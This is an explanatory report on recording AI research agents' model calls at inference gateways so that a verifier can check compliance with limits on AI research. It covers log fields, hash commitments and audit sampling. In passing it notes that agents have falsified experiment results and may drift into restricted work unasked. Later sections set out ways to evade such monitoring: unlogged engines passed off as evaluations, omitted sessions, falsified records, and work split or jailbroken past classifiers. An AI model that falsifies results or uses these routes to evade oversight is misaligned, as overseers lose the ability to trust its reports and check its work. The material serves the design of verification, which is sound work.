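# Logging AI research agents' model calls at the inference gateway

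## How an AI research agent's model call is served and recorded

An AI research agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with tools, to do AI research tasks such as writing training code, launching experiments, reading the results, and choosing what to try next. AI companies increasingly run such agents on their own models. Each step an agent takes is a separate request to a model, and running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. A company can route all these requests through a shared service, the inference gateway, which checks who sent each request and forwards it to a server that runs the model.

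The gateway can record every request it handles, including the caller, the time, the model, the amount of text in and out and, if the company keeps it, the text itself. Engineers collect these gateway records to divide up costs and find faults. If a law or treaty prohibited certain AI research, or limited how much of it agents may do, the records could also help check compliance, though nobody designed them for that. A log of what agents asked their models to do is an obvious place to start looking for this restricted research. The developer is the company that runs the inference and must show compliance. The verifier is the outside party that checks the developer's claims, perhaps a treaty body, a rival state or an auditor.

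### From the scaffold to the accelerator and back

The scaffold is the program around the model. It builds the prompt, sends it to the model, and acts on the output. InfoQ (2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The model only produces text, so to use a tool, such as a file editor or a command shell, it outputs the tool's name and inputs. The scaffold runs the tool, appends the result and the model's reasoning to the prompt, and calls the model again. This cycle repeats until the model's response marks the turn as finished. One instruction from a person can start many of these cycles. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex Agent Loop* notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

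A prompt travels as an ordinary web request that carries a credential, a model name and the text. LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, issues "virtual keys" as credentials and links each one to a user, a team, a project and an organisation, so the gateway can use the key to identify whose request it has received. The request must then be routed to a server. Kubernetes, an open-source system for running software across large groups of machines, has an extension for this. The extension's *Introduction* defines an inference gateway as a proxy (a server that receives requests and passes them on) coupled with an "endpoint picker", which chooses the server that should answer. The gateway first selects a pool of servers, which all share the same accelerator type, base model and serving software, according to Kubernetes' *Inference Pool*. The endpoint picker then compares the servers in that pool by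 queue length and memory state, and the gateway forwards the request to the one the picker chooses.

Google Cloud's *About GKE Inference Gateway powered by llm-d* describes a commercial version and gives more detail about the early steps. This gateway reads the model's name from the request body, applies the operator's routing rules to that name, and can run the prompt and later the response through a content filter that keeps its own logs.

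The chosen server runs the inference engine, the software that holds the model's weights on accelerators and computes the answer. The weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set in training and determine how the model responds. Accelerators are the chips, mostly GPUs, that do the arithmetic. The engine processes text as tokens, which are chunks often shorter than a word, and it works in two phases. In prompt processing, it runs all the prompt's tokens through the weights, largely in parallel, and stores intermediate results for each token in the key-value cache. In token generation, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each pass produces a probability for every possible next token. The engine draws one according to the sampling settings in the request (a higher "temperature" makes unlikely tokens more likely), adds it to the sequence, and starts the next pass.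 The finished answer, or completion, goes back through the gateway to the scaffold, and the gateway can then fill in its record.

Each prompt an agent sends contains nearly everything in the one before, so the total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of steps. If the first prompt has P tokens and each step adds d more, the kth call sends P + (k − 1)d tokens, and n calls together send nP + d·n(n − 1)/2. With a first prompt of 10,000 tokens, 1,000 new tokens per step and 100 steps, the scaffold sends 5.95 million tokens, of which only 109,000 are new.

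Prompt caching spares the engine most of this work. It stores the intermediate results from one call and reuses them in the next, for as much of the new prompt as matches the old one from the beginning. The match has to be exact, so Codex puts stable material (system instructions, tool definitions, configuration) first and only ever appends to the end (Vaughan, 2026, *Prompt Caching in Codex CLI*). The latest tool result is always new, so the engine always has to process it (Vaughan, 2026, *Inside the Codex Agent Loop*). Caching also affects routing. The cache sits in a particular server's memory, and Google's endpoint picker gives a higher score to a server that already holds a longer matching stretch of the prompt. Successive calls from one agent will therefore tend to land on the same machine. Ordinary load balancers handle inference badly partly because they treat each web request as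 independent, while inference is "partially stateful" (Kubernetes, 2025, *Introducing Gateway API Inference Extension*).

Because of caching, a log's input-token count alone is a poor measure of the work done. In the example above, the total input is about 55 times the number of prompt tokens that an engine with perfect caching would have processed.

### What a record can hold

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises the data software emits about its own operation. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation with a start, an end and a list of attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out the attributes for one model call and how strongly the project urges developers to fill in each. Only two attributes are always required, the kind of operation (such as "chat") and the name of the provider. The requested model's name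 is required if it is available, and token counts are only recommended, so a record could conform to the standard and still contain almost no information useful to a verifier.

The standard is also still changing. According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, version 1.40 added the fields for cached tokens and version 1.41 added the field for reasoning tokens, which a model generates to work through a problem before it answers. Logs from older software will lack both. The project has since moved the conventions to their own repository, which TrueFoundry, another software vendor, describes as still marked "Development".

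The table compares this standard with the record that LiteLLM produces, which LiteLLM's *StandardLoggingPayload Specification* lists field by field.

| Information | OpenTelemetry's model-call span | LiteLLM's record |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | No dedicated field | Hash of the key; user, team, project and organisation; network address if available |
| Session | Conversation ID, when available | Session ID, if the operator turns it on; trace ID that links related calls |
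| Time | Start and end | Start, end and first token |
| Model name | Name in the request; name in the response | Name in the request; ID of the deployment that served it |
| Exact checkpoint | No field | No field |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, seed and others | Model parameters |
| Input and output tokens | Recommended | Yes |
| Cached and reasoning tokens | Yes, in recent versions | In the provider's usage data and the cost breakdown, where available |
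| Prompt and completion | Only if the operator opts in | In the full record, but off by default in the log database |
| Tool calls | Inside the prompt and completion; separate span for execution | Inside the prompt and completion; extra data for some tools |

OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* attribute list recommends that the input token count include cached tokens and that the output token count include reasoning tokens. Adding these counts together would therefore count the cached and reasoning tokens twice. To find how many prompt tokens were freshly processed, a reader has to subtract the cached tokens from the input count.

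By default, operators record the outline of a call but not its text. OpenTelemetry recommends that software leave out prompts and completions unless the operator asks for them, because they are large, often sensitive, and may fall under privacy rules. For production systems with heavy traffic, it suggests storing the text elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference to it in the span. This might suit a verifier well, since a developer could let the verifier inspect the outline and release the text only in particular cases.

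LiteLLM's log database also leaves out prompt and response text by default. According to LiteLLM's *Getting Started with UI Logs*, an operator who turns on text storage can still switch it off for one key or team. Calls from that key or team are then recorded with their cost, tokens and identity, but with an empty prompt and response. The setting applies only to the database, and other logging tools connected to the gateway still receive the text. So whether a company logs its prompts may depend on the team and the store. LiteLLM deletes old rows only if the operator sets a retention period, and the example in its manual is seven days.

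LiteLLM's *Logging* manual describes a "no-log" flag that a caller can put in a request to turn off logging for that call, unless the operator has disabled the flag. According to the manual, LiteLLM also assigns each call a unique ID and can forward a tracing identifier to an inference engine that the company runs itself. If the engine logs that identifier, an auditor can match the engine's records against LiteLLM's.

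### Why a model's name is weak evidence

Neither format has a field for the exact checkpoint, a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in training. A developer may have many checkpoints in service at once, including ones it has never released. The records instead hold a name, which is set in a configuration file that the operator can change at any time.

According to Kubernetes' *Inference Model Rewrite* page, an operator can map a requested model name to a particular version, send every unrecognised name to a default model, or split the traffic for one name between two versions by weighted random choice. Engineers use the split to test a new version on a small share of users. In a test in Kubernetes' rollout guide, a script sent 20 requests for a model named "food-review" with a 90/10 split; version 1 answered 17 and version 2 answered 3. A log that kept only the requested name would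 not show which version answered each request.

Recording the model name given in the response helps, and OpenTelemetry has a separate field for it (its example pairs a request for "gpt-4" with a response from "gpt-4-0613"), but that name is still a label somebody assigned. LiteLLM's deployment ID is a string of 64 hexadecimal characters in the manual's example. A reader could easily mistake it for a fingerprint of the weights, but the specification defines it as the ID of the deployment. OpenTelemetry also warns that the provider field reflects the recording software's "best knowledge" and may not match the actual provider, since one company's interface can serve another's model.

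A checkpoint hash would be a much stronger identifier. A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint that anyone can compute from a file, and changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Nobody can feasibly construct a different set of weights with the same hash. If each record carried the hash, a verifier who later received the weights could confirm that they matched the record, and a developer could not quietly give an old name to a new model. The hash would have to include any adapters, which are small sets of additional weights that change the behaviour of a shared base model. Versions 1 and 2 of "food-review" were two adapters on one base, so the base model's hash would be the same for both.

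Even so, the developer's software writes the hash to the log. The hash identifies which weights the developer claims to have used, but it doesn't prove that the engine used them.

### Two records from one experiment

Autoresearch, a small public project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, shows what these fields look like when an agent does research. It gives a coding agent a working setup for training a small language model and lets it experiment overnight. Karpathy, quoted by turab45 in *karpathy/autoresearch*, says the agent changes the code, trains for five minutes, checks whether the result improved, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. According to Data Science Dojo, the training run sends all its output to a log file, from which the agent extracts only the peak memory use and the validation score. The score is a loss, measured in bits per byte of text the model did not train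 on, so lower is better.

The table shows two successive records for this agent from a hypothetical gateway that keeps everything. The identifiers, times and token counts are invented, but the second record's score and memory figure come from the training script's sample output in programmerraja's *Autoresearch*.

| Field | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Caller | Key "pretraining-agent-07" | Key "pretraining-agent-07" |
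| Session | 4417 | 4417 |
| Start and end | 14:02:10 to 14:02:31 | 14:07:49 to 14:07:57 |
| Model name in the request | "research-main" | "research-main" |
| Input tokens (cached) | 21,400 (20,900) | 22,080 (21,400) |
| Output tokens (reasoning) | 620 (380) | 210 (120) |
| Latest tool result in the prompt | Score of the previous experiment: 1.241 | Score 1.234; peak memory 12,345 MB |
| Completion | Shell command: halve the learning rate in the training script, run it, write its output to a file, print two lines of that file | Shell command: save the change to the project's history |

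The text shows that the agent tried a lower learning rate (how much training adjusts the weights at each step), the loss fell from 1.241 to 1.234, and the agent kept the change. The token counts are consistent with this, since the second prompt consists of the first prompt's 21,400 tokens, the 620 tokens of the model's reply, and about 60 tokens of tool result.

Those 60 tokens are all the gateway received of the experiment. Between 14:02:31 and 14:07:49, the scaffold executed the command, and a training process started on an accelerator, read its data, updated weights for five minutes and wrote its progress to a file. None of this passed through the gateway, because none of it was a request to a served model. The result reached the gateway at 14:07:49 only because the scaffold had copied two lines of the file into the next prompt. If a person had read the file instead and closed the session,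 the log would end with the command and no outcome.

The records show a verifier the agent's intent in unusual detail, down to the line of code it changed, but very little about the scale of its runs. A run on one GPU and a run on ten thousand could each return a score and a memory figure, and the two records would look alike unless the command or the surrounding text revealed the size. Nothing at the gateway guarantees that the number in the prompt matches the number in the file, and agents have at times falsified such results.

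OpenTelemetry defines a more direct record of tool use: a separate span for each tool execution, with optional fields for the tool's inputs and result. But the software that runs the tool has to write that span, and in an agent this software is the scaffold. OpenTelemetry notes that application code often runs tools directly, and it encourages developers to add the recording by hand where automatic methods miss it. Developers may leave it out of any new scaffold. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* cover higher-level operations, such as creating an agent, and recording these depends on the agent's framework in much the same way.

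### Why a rule on automated research would look here

A rule-maker could choose other places to watch. The system that assigns accelerators to jobs records every training run, including the five minutes that the gateway missed, but its records don't distinguish runs that an agent designed and launched from those that a person did. The scaffolds hold the most detailed record of what agents do, but one company may have dozens of them, with different owners, and a capable engineer can write a new one in an afternoon.

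The gateway has two advantages over both. First, an agent cannot take a step without calling a model, so automated research produces model calls roughly in proportion to the number of steps the agents take. Second, a coding assistant, an overnight experiment loop and a home-made script can all send their calls through the same routing point, regardless of what their developers chose to log. Google describes its gateway's request flow as "common for all clients", and a single gateway can serve several pools of models. These gateways are commercial and open-source products, and the largest AI developers' internal systems may look different. But any company with many teams competing for scarce accelerators has its own reasons to want one place that checks credentials and assigns capacity.

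A drawback of logging at the gateway is that unrelated model calls pass through it too. A person asking for help with a spreadsheet and an agent tuning a training run may use the same model on the same afternoon. Identifying the research calls, and then the restricted research among them, requires either the text of the calls or careful inference from their metadata.

How far a verifier can rely on the records depends on their coverage and fidelity. Coverage is the share of all inference that produces a gateway record. It falls when a call carries a flag that suppresses logging or when inference bypasses the gateway, and both cases are called unlogged inference. Coverage also depends on the unit used to measure it. A developer that logs 99 of every 100 calls has 99 percent coverage by count, but far less by tokens if the missing call is an agent's longest. Fidelity is whether a record correctly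 identifies the model that ran, its input and its output. Even with full coverage of the "food-review" test, a verifier who read only the requested model names would not know which model had answered any of the calls. A record that reproduces the falsified score word for word has perfect fidelity, because the prompt did contain that number.

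## What proposals for verifying research restrictions ask of inference records

A developer writes its own gateway records, so a verifier has to treat them as claims to be checked. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the fullest account of how to do this. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and in 2025 he and colleagues drafted an international agreement to halt the development of more capable AI. The draft would ban research likely to advance frontier capabilities but let companies keep serving their existing models. Much legal inference would therefore continue, and an agent doing restricted research might use the same models and chips as everyone else.

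Scher lists 28 ways to build confidence in compliance. Most, such as whistleblower rewards, search warrants and sting operations, have little to do with inference. He groups them by target and ranks them informally within each group, weighing benefits against drawbacks. Monitoring the content of inference ranks second among the five methods for monitored chips, behind reviewing training runs for new techniques. Keeping records and disclosing them on request ranks tenth among the twelve methods for organisations that have declared themselves to the verifier.

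### A classifier on every call

Scher proposes running classifiers over all inference content, including users' prompts, tool use and model outputs. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that checks whether text falls into a prohibited category. Many AI companies already screen their traffic this way. He expects little difficulty in adding AI research to the list of prohibited uses, but a lot in proving to outside inspectors that the monitoring is comprehensive.

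The developer's engineers know where the company's models run and can read the serving code, but an inspector has to establish that every call reaches the classifier and that nobody removes the alerts. Proving this at one data centre does not prove it at another. Scher argues that because inference needs relatively few chips, the method would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant clusters.

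Restricted work might also get past a classifier that reads it. Scher warns that users, or the models themselves, could disguise it as something permitted, much as jailbreaks get prompts past today's filters. An agent might split a project into small coding tasks, none of which looks like research on its own.

A less demanding option is for a high-risk organisation to keep an auditable record of important activities, including code changes and compute workloads, and give inspectors the parts they request. Scher thinks this would be easier to introduce than stationing auditors on site, and probably more palatable, but would provide weaker evidence. As an alternative, he suggests a cryptographically signed ledger of the organisation's code, kept for later audit.

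Gateway logs would make such a ledger harder to falsify because they are a second record of the same work. In the autoresearch example, the agent's change to the learning rate appears in both a completion and the project's saved history. A developer who wanted to hide the experiment would have to alter both consistently.

### Which violators would leave records

Gateway records are most likely to catch established AI companies, one of the three kinds of violator that Scher considers. The verifier knows who these companies are, and Scher describes them as highly competent and generally law-abiding, with OpenAI, DeepSeek and Prime Intellect as examples. Their records could expose a team that misread the rules or quietly ignored them, or an agent that drifted from permitted into restricted work without being asked to. The records would help much less if a company's leaders decided to cheat,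 because they also control the gateway.

A verifier would not know to ask for records from a covert state project with a secret data centre. Scher considers secret data centres the most difficult challenge. Automating AI research would make it harder, because most of this research now needs both human experts and compute, while a project with sufficiently capable models would need only compute, and perhaps not much of it. He cites work by Barnett, who found that developers had produced about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing capacity than that of eight H100s (Nvidia data-centre chips). A covert project might still want to train models on large monitored clusters, where inspectors could spot its new methods, but it would need those clusters far less for inference.

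The remaining group is rogue academics and other researchers with few resources. If they pay for access to a commercial model, the provider's gateway records their calls, and a classifier there might flag those calls. But nobody else has a record of the calls if they download a model with public weights and run it on their own machines.

### Accounting for every copy of a model

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) set two conditions for verifying how anyone uses a model. The verifier must know about every running copy, and every known copy must have the agreed oversight. A gateway cannot meet the first condition by itself, because it receives nothing from copies running elsewhere.

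Scher and Thiergart's most promising solution is to secure a model's weights so tightly that they never leave a small number of monitored data centres, so that all inference happens where the verifier can watch it. This security would have to hold against insiders, including the developer. They estimate that achieving it would take one to five years, and warn that it may be the only chance to monitor inference. Inference on a capable model whose weights are already public can no longer be monitored this way.

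For oversight, they suggest classifiers much like those in the 2026 catalogue, but they expect that verifying the classifiers are running properly will be difficult. A data centre that both sides trust might re-check the declared classifier results on a subset of requests. For this, the developer would have to record the classifier's version and result along with the text.

In the scheme described in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a developer would first declare its large computing clusters and what it used them for. The declaration would include model weights, training code, and the prompts and outputs from deployment. The verifier would then check that the declared uses were accurate and compliant, that the declared clusters had been used for nothing else, and that the developer had no undeclared clusters. Gateway records could form the inference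 part of such a declaration.

A cheater would target the weakest check, so the scheme is roughly as strong as that check. Even a perfectly accurate log adds little if the developer can run a second cluster unnoticed. Baker and colleagues limit their analysis to uses of thousands of chips over several months, and much research by agents could fall below that threshold. They also acknowledge that small violations may be hard to distinguish from statistical noise with methods based on sampling.

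The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US policy organisation, recommended in August 2026 that the government and industry develop several verification technologies. One is the spot check, in which a verifier's system automatically re-runs a small part of the developer's workload and compares the results. Another is a trusted AI inspector, which reads sensitive material, gives a minimal answer such as "the agreement was not breached", and then has its memory wiped. IFP considers none of these technologies mature and reports that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work in the field.

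A check on old records is worth little if the developer can rewrite them after learning which ones the verifier wants to see.

### Fixing the log without disclosing it

The developer could prevent this suspicion by handing over every record as it is written, but few companies would agree to that. With a cryptographic commitment, the developer keeps the records and gives the verifier only a fingerprint of them.

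A hash chain is the simplest version. Let H be a cryptographic hash function, the same kind of function that could fingerprint a checkpoint. For each new record rₖ, the gateway computes

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, rₖ),

which is the fingerprint of the new record joined to the previous fingerprint. Every hour, say, the developer sends the verifier the latest value, typically 32 bytes long. If someone later edits, deletes or inserts an earlier record, the recomputed chain will no longer end in the value the verifier holds.

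Chains are clumsy for spot checks because, to confirm one record, the verifier has to recompute the chain from that record to the end of the hour, which requires information about every record in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining fingerprints in pairs. With four records, the gateway computes their fingerprints a, b, c and d, then the pair fingerprints H(a, b) and H(c, d), and finally the root, H(H(a, b), H(c, d)). The developer sends only the root. To prove later that the third record was in the log, the developer reveals that record, d and H(a, b). The verifier computes c from the record, then H(c, d), then the root, and checks that it matches the root the developer sent.

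Each time the number of records doubles, the proof grows by one fingerprint, so the proof for a log of about a million records needs 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes, and the proof for a log of about a billion needs 30.

Several details matter in practice:

- **Random padding.** Some records are short enough to guess. The developer should add a secret random value to each before hashing it, so that the verifier can't test guesses against the fingerprints.
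- **Separate fingerprints for metadata and text.** The developer can then reveal the caller, time and token counts of a call without revealing the prompt.
- **A declared total.** The developer commits to the number of records in each batch. The verifier can then pick any position from the first to the last and expect to find something there.
- **Linked batches.** Each hour's root includes the previous one, so nobody can swap out a whole hour.

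The verifier picks random positions only after it has received the commitment, and the developer must produce the records at those positions. If the developer refuses, the agreement can treat the refusal itself as a violation. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear non-proliferation, where refusing to cooperate can count as a sign of a substantive violation. The two sides can also generate the positions jointly, each contributing a secret number it committed to beforehand. This prevents the developer from predicting the sample and the verifier from steering it towards the most valuable prompts.

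A commitment proves that a record existed in its present form at a certain time, but not that the record was true. A dishonest developer can still commit to a false record, but it has to write that record before it knows which ones the verifier will choose or what other evidence may turn up.

### How many records to check

If a fraction f of the committed records is false, a randomly chosen record is true with probability 1 − f. All n records in a random sample are true with probability (1 − f)ⁿ, so the chance of drawing at least one false record is

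1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 0.1% of the records are false (f = 0.1%), a random sample of 3,000 (n = 3,000) has about a 95% chance of including at least one false record. That chance depends heavily on the share of false records but hardly at all on the size of the log, as long as the log is much larger than the sample.

| Share of records that are false | False records in a log of one billion | Sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing one |
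|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 29,956 |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | About 3 million |

A thousand false records could hide ten agent sessions of 100 calls each, which might be enough for a useful piece of research. Sampling therefore works well against large-scale falsification but poorly against a developer that hides only a few sessions. The verifier can improve its chances by sampling more heavily from long calls or from suspicious categories, such as calls from research teams.

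The formula also assumes that the verifier recognises every false record it draws. If the check exposes only half of them, the effective share falls to f/2 and the verifier needs about twice as many samples. False alarms are harder to handle. At f = 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 contains three false records on average. If honest records also fail the check one time in a thousand, perhaps because re-running a model doesn't always reproduce its output exactly, an honest developer will average three failures too. The verifier would then need a more accurate check or a larger sample. For ambiguous results, Baker and colleagues suggest responses that escalate from requests for clarification to focused investigations and partial penalties.

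The same arithmetic applies to restricted research that the developer recorded truthfully, with f as the share of records that contain it, but not to unlogged inference. Suppose a developer truthfully logs 900 million calls and runs another 100 million on a cluster with no gateway. The verifier could check all 900 million records and find nothing wrong, because calls that were never recorded cannot be sampled.

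Some omissions can be detected from the remaining records. If the developer drops one call from the middle of an agent's session, the next prompt will usually contain a completion that no logged call produced. This check works only if the log keeps the text and the scaffold hasn't shortened the history, and it can't detect the omission of a whole session.

A verifier needs evidence from outside the log to find missing sessions. Baker and colleagues suggest that employees could privately check the declarations relevant to their own work, and an engineer might notice that last month's experiments were absent. Scher would compare an organisation's records with its visible outputs, such as product releases. A verifier can also compare the log with physical measurements of the chips and the network.

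### Why a sample can deter

Sampling can be useful even if it misses some false records. IFP compares spot checks to tax audits, which deter cheating even though the authorities never examine most receipts.

In 2007 Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell formalized this idea in cryptography as the "covert adversary", a participant who is willing to break a protocol in any way but doesn't want to be caught. Cryptographers had usually assumed that a participant either follows the rules while trying to learn secrets or will do anything regardless of the consequences. Protocols that protect against the second kind of participant are inefficient. A protocol that protects against a covert adversary only has to detect cheating with at least some fixed probability, which Aumann and Lindell call the deterrence factor.

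The required probability of detection depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. Let G be the value of the restricted research to the developer, L the penalty if caught, and p the chance of being caught. Nobody can confiscate a research result, so the developer keeps what it has learned even if caught. On these assumptions, cheating is worthwhile if G is greater than pL. At p = 95%, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough to deter cheating. A sample of 300 records gives p = 26% when 0.1% of records are false, and the penalty then has to be almost four times the gain.

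Repeated checks make up for small samples. If a developer keeps falsifying 0.1% of its records, a verifier who draws 300 every month has a 97% chance of drawing a false one within a year. Repeated checks are less likely to catch falsification during a single burst of research that ends after a few weeks.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, apply a similar distinction to hardware. They propose a tamper-resistant device attached to an AI chip that checks what the chip is used for. They say that leaving evidence of tampering is enough to discourage covert adversaries, but that for overt adversaries, who don't mind discovery, the device must be able to disable the chip permanently before anyone can bypass the device. A log cannot disable anything, so a state that believed a few months of open research would give it a decisive advantage might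 stop sending commitments, and sampling would not deter it.

Sampling also deters only cheating it can detect, such as falsifying records. A rational developer with a 95% chance of being caught falsifying records would consider running inference without logging it. If the chance of being caught doing that is 5%, the larger sample has mostly changed how the developer cheats. Beyond some point, a verifier gains more from looking for unlogged inference than from checking more records.

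The penalties would have some effect even without these measures. Scher guesses that criminalising frontier research would cut total effort on it to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative and says it depends on credible enforcement.

### Trade secrets, privacy, surveillance and storage

Developers' most obvious objection is that a research agent's prompts are full of trade secrets, including unreleased code, experimental results and ideas that a competitor would pay for. The usual reply is that the verifier needn't read them. The commitments reveal almost nothing, and a sample of 3,000 from a billion records exposes three in every million. Baker and colleagues would run the checks inside a computer cluster that both sides have secured, which can take in a lot of information but output only something like "pass" or "fail". An alternative is Confidential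 Computing, a set of hardware features that let two parties run an agreed program on private data without seeing each other's inputs.

This is a good answer in principle, but the equipment isn't ready. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions of Confidential Computing, and Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". IFP notes that a developer could plant text designed to jailbreak an AI inspector. A developer that opens its research prompts to a foreign verifier is taking a real risk until such systems have survived serious attacks.

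Logging also raises a privacy problem, because employees use the same gateway for personal questions, legal drafts and complaints about their managers. Scher observes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people, which suggests reading only the agents' calls. The gateway could separate the two by credential, but anyone who wanted to hide an agent could give it an employee's credential. Screening all calls automatically, with human review only when needed, closes that loophole but gives employees less privacy. Scher favours this approach for automated monitoring generally.

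A system that can find AI research in everyone's prompts could also find political dissent. Scher lists repression, suppression of legitimate research and surveillance overreach among the possible misuses of verification. To reduce these risks, the two sides could inspect the classifier's code and lock it in advance. Petrie and Aarne would allow changes to the rules only with approval from stakeholders named beforehand. Baker and colleagues would also protect ordinary users by limiting verification to very large uses of compute.

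This last safeguard conflicts with a ban on research, however the logs are designed. If eight chips are enough to develop many important techniques, a verifier that ignores everything below thousands of chips will miss much of what the ban is meant to stop. A lower threshold would extend verification to universities, small companies and perhaps individuals.

The logs could be small enough to weaken objections about storage. Scher and Thiergart estimate, for another purpose, that 128 H100s running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model, would take in about 40,000 tokens, or 85 kilobytes of uncompressed text, per second. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take in 5.7 terabytes a day and about 2 petabytes a year, which would fit in a single rack of hard drives. This estimate is rough, and newer chips process more text. It also assumes that the log stores repeated text only once; saving every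 agent prompt in full would make the log far larger.

The retention period for the text is harder to settle. A commitment lasts indefinitely, but the developer can't open a record that it has deleted. The seven-day retention period in LiteLLM's example would suit a verifier who samples every day, but would be useless if a whistleblower came forward six months later. A long archive of research prompts would also attract thieves. As a compromise, the developer could delete most of the text after a few months but keep the metadata, the commitments and any records already under investigation.

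### What the law requires

US law in late 2026 requires little of what these proposals ask for. California's SB 53 is in force, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require frontier developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks that also covers models used only inside the company. According to IFP, neither law requires any disclosure specific to automated AI research. A developer could publish the framework without showing gateway records to anyone outside the company.

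SB 53 protects employees who report activities they reasonably believe create a catastrophic danger or break the law. An employee who reported unlogged research agents might be protected if the agents were dangerous enough. Reporting the missing records alone would probably not be protected, unless another law required the company to keep them.

IFP also describes two federal bills that would go further. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Department of Commerce confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, would require reports on internal models, including any that had shown, unprompted, that they could materially accelerate or automate AI research. As IFP describes them, both bills would require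 reports about internal models rather than logs of their use, although accurate incident reports would be hard to write without logs.

IFP recommends that companies voluntarily publish how their use of AI in research is changing, how they divide compute between activities, and how often people review or intervene in the work they delegate to models. It opposes making this disclosure a legal requirement. A developer could calculate some of these figures from its gateway records.

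## How inference can run without passing the gateway

Anyone who has a model's weights and enough accelerators can start an inference engine and send it prompts without going through a gateway. Calls normally go through the gateway only because a company has set up its network that way, and an agent's scaffold works just as well when it calls an engine directly.

An inference engine doesn't need much hardware. Artificial Analysis benchmarks AI models and hardware, and its *Inference Serving Configurations* lists the 108 set-ups the company has used to test accelerators since June 2026. Several of them run DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose weights anyone can download, on two GPUs with a free open-source engine and no gateway.

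### Unlogged inference that nobody is hiding

Much of the unlogged inference inside an AI company probably comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Every attempt involves inference, and when the task is to fix a bug or speed up a training script, one attempt is a complete agent session with tools and dozens of model calls.

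Engineers skip the gateway in reinforcement learning because the model's weights keep changing. A gateway routes requests to a named model that usually stays the same for days or weeks. A reinforcement-learning run may update its model every few minutes, and the inference engine has to get the new weights from the training program each time. The training program also needs the exact tokens and their probabilities, not just the text. TRL, an open-source training library from Hugging Face, therefore connects the training program directly to the engine, with no need for a gateway. Its documentation describes running the engine either inside the training program, on the same GPUs, or as a separate server that the training program calls and updates.

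Even if the developer logged these sessions, a verifier could rarely re-run them, because each update creates a new checkpoint and developers save only some checkpoints.

Batch evaluation can bypass the gateway. Engineers run the same tests on one checkpoint after another, often with thousands of questions at a time. vLLM, a widely used open-source engine, has a mode for this that its documentation calls offline inference, in which a program loads the weights, works through a list of prompts and exits without starting a web server. Many of these checkpoints are in use for only a few hours, so registering one with the gateway could take longer than testing it. Engineers also don't want their tests to compete with customers for capacity.

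Synthetic data is text generated by one model to train another. A job may produce billions of tokens over several days, and nobody is waiting for individual answers, so the gateway's load balancing and per-user limits are of little use. The job saves its output as the dataset, which a verifier could inspect instead of gateway records, provided the developer also kept the prompts and the model version.

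Researchers also run test servers. Someone who has changed a model or an inference engine usually loads it on a few reserved GPUs and calls it directly, because a modified copy doesn't belong in a gateway's pool of identical servers. The researcher may also want to inspect intermediate values inside the model, which a gateway doesn't return.

Test servers matter most to a verifier because they accept any prompt, whereas an evaluation job runs through a fixed list of questions. When the main service is slow, a researcher can point a coding agent at a test server, and the agent's work then leaves no gateway record, even though nobody meant to hide it. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens unless the developer measures how much of its inference goes through the gateway.

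### Inference that someone wants to hide

A developer that wanted to cheat could load another copy of its best model on declared chips, run research agents on it without going through the gateway, and describe the job as evaluation. The job would use the same software as a real evaluation, and the extra copy wouldn't stand out because every server behind the gateway already holds one. The developer would need no new hardware, and perhaps only a few people would have to know.

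Inference can also bypass the gateway by running on undeclared chips, though this is harder to arrange. Scher notes that, under most plausible rules, automating restricted research would require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a sufficiently capable model. He doubts that company security could stop a well-resourced state from stealing the weights, so controls would have to focus on the chips. Scher and Thiergart think that tracking chips through the supply chain is more promising than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could count the chips at each site and install cameras to check that none leave. Small clusters could still go undetected, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster with the capacity of eight H100s.

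Using an openly available model doesn't require anyone to steal or copy anything. Its main drawback for a cheater is that it may be worse at research than the developer's own, but an agent could still use it for the easier steps of a project.

An employee could also send the work to another company's API, the interface through which outside customers call its models. The calls would then be recorded at that company's gateway instead of the developer's. A verifier with access to both companies could find them under the developer's account, but this method fails if the employee uses a personal account or the other company is in a country outside the agreement.

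A verifier who discovers an unlogged engine can't easily tell whether its owner forgot to register it or is hiding it. If the rules let developers run evaluations and test servers without logging, a developer who is hiding an engine can claim it was used for one of these. Requiring developers to declare such uses beforehand makes any undeclared engine a violation, so the verifier doesn't have to prove what it was for.

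### How many chips a thousand agents would need

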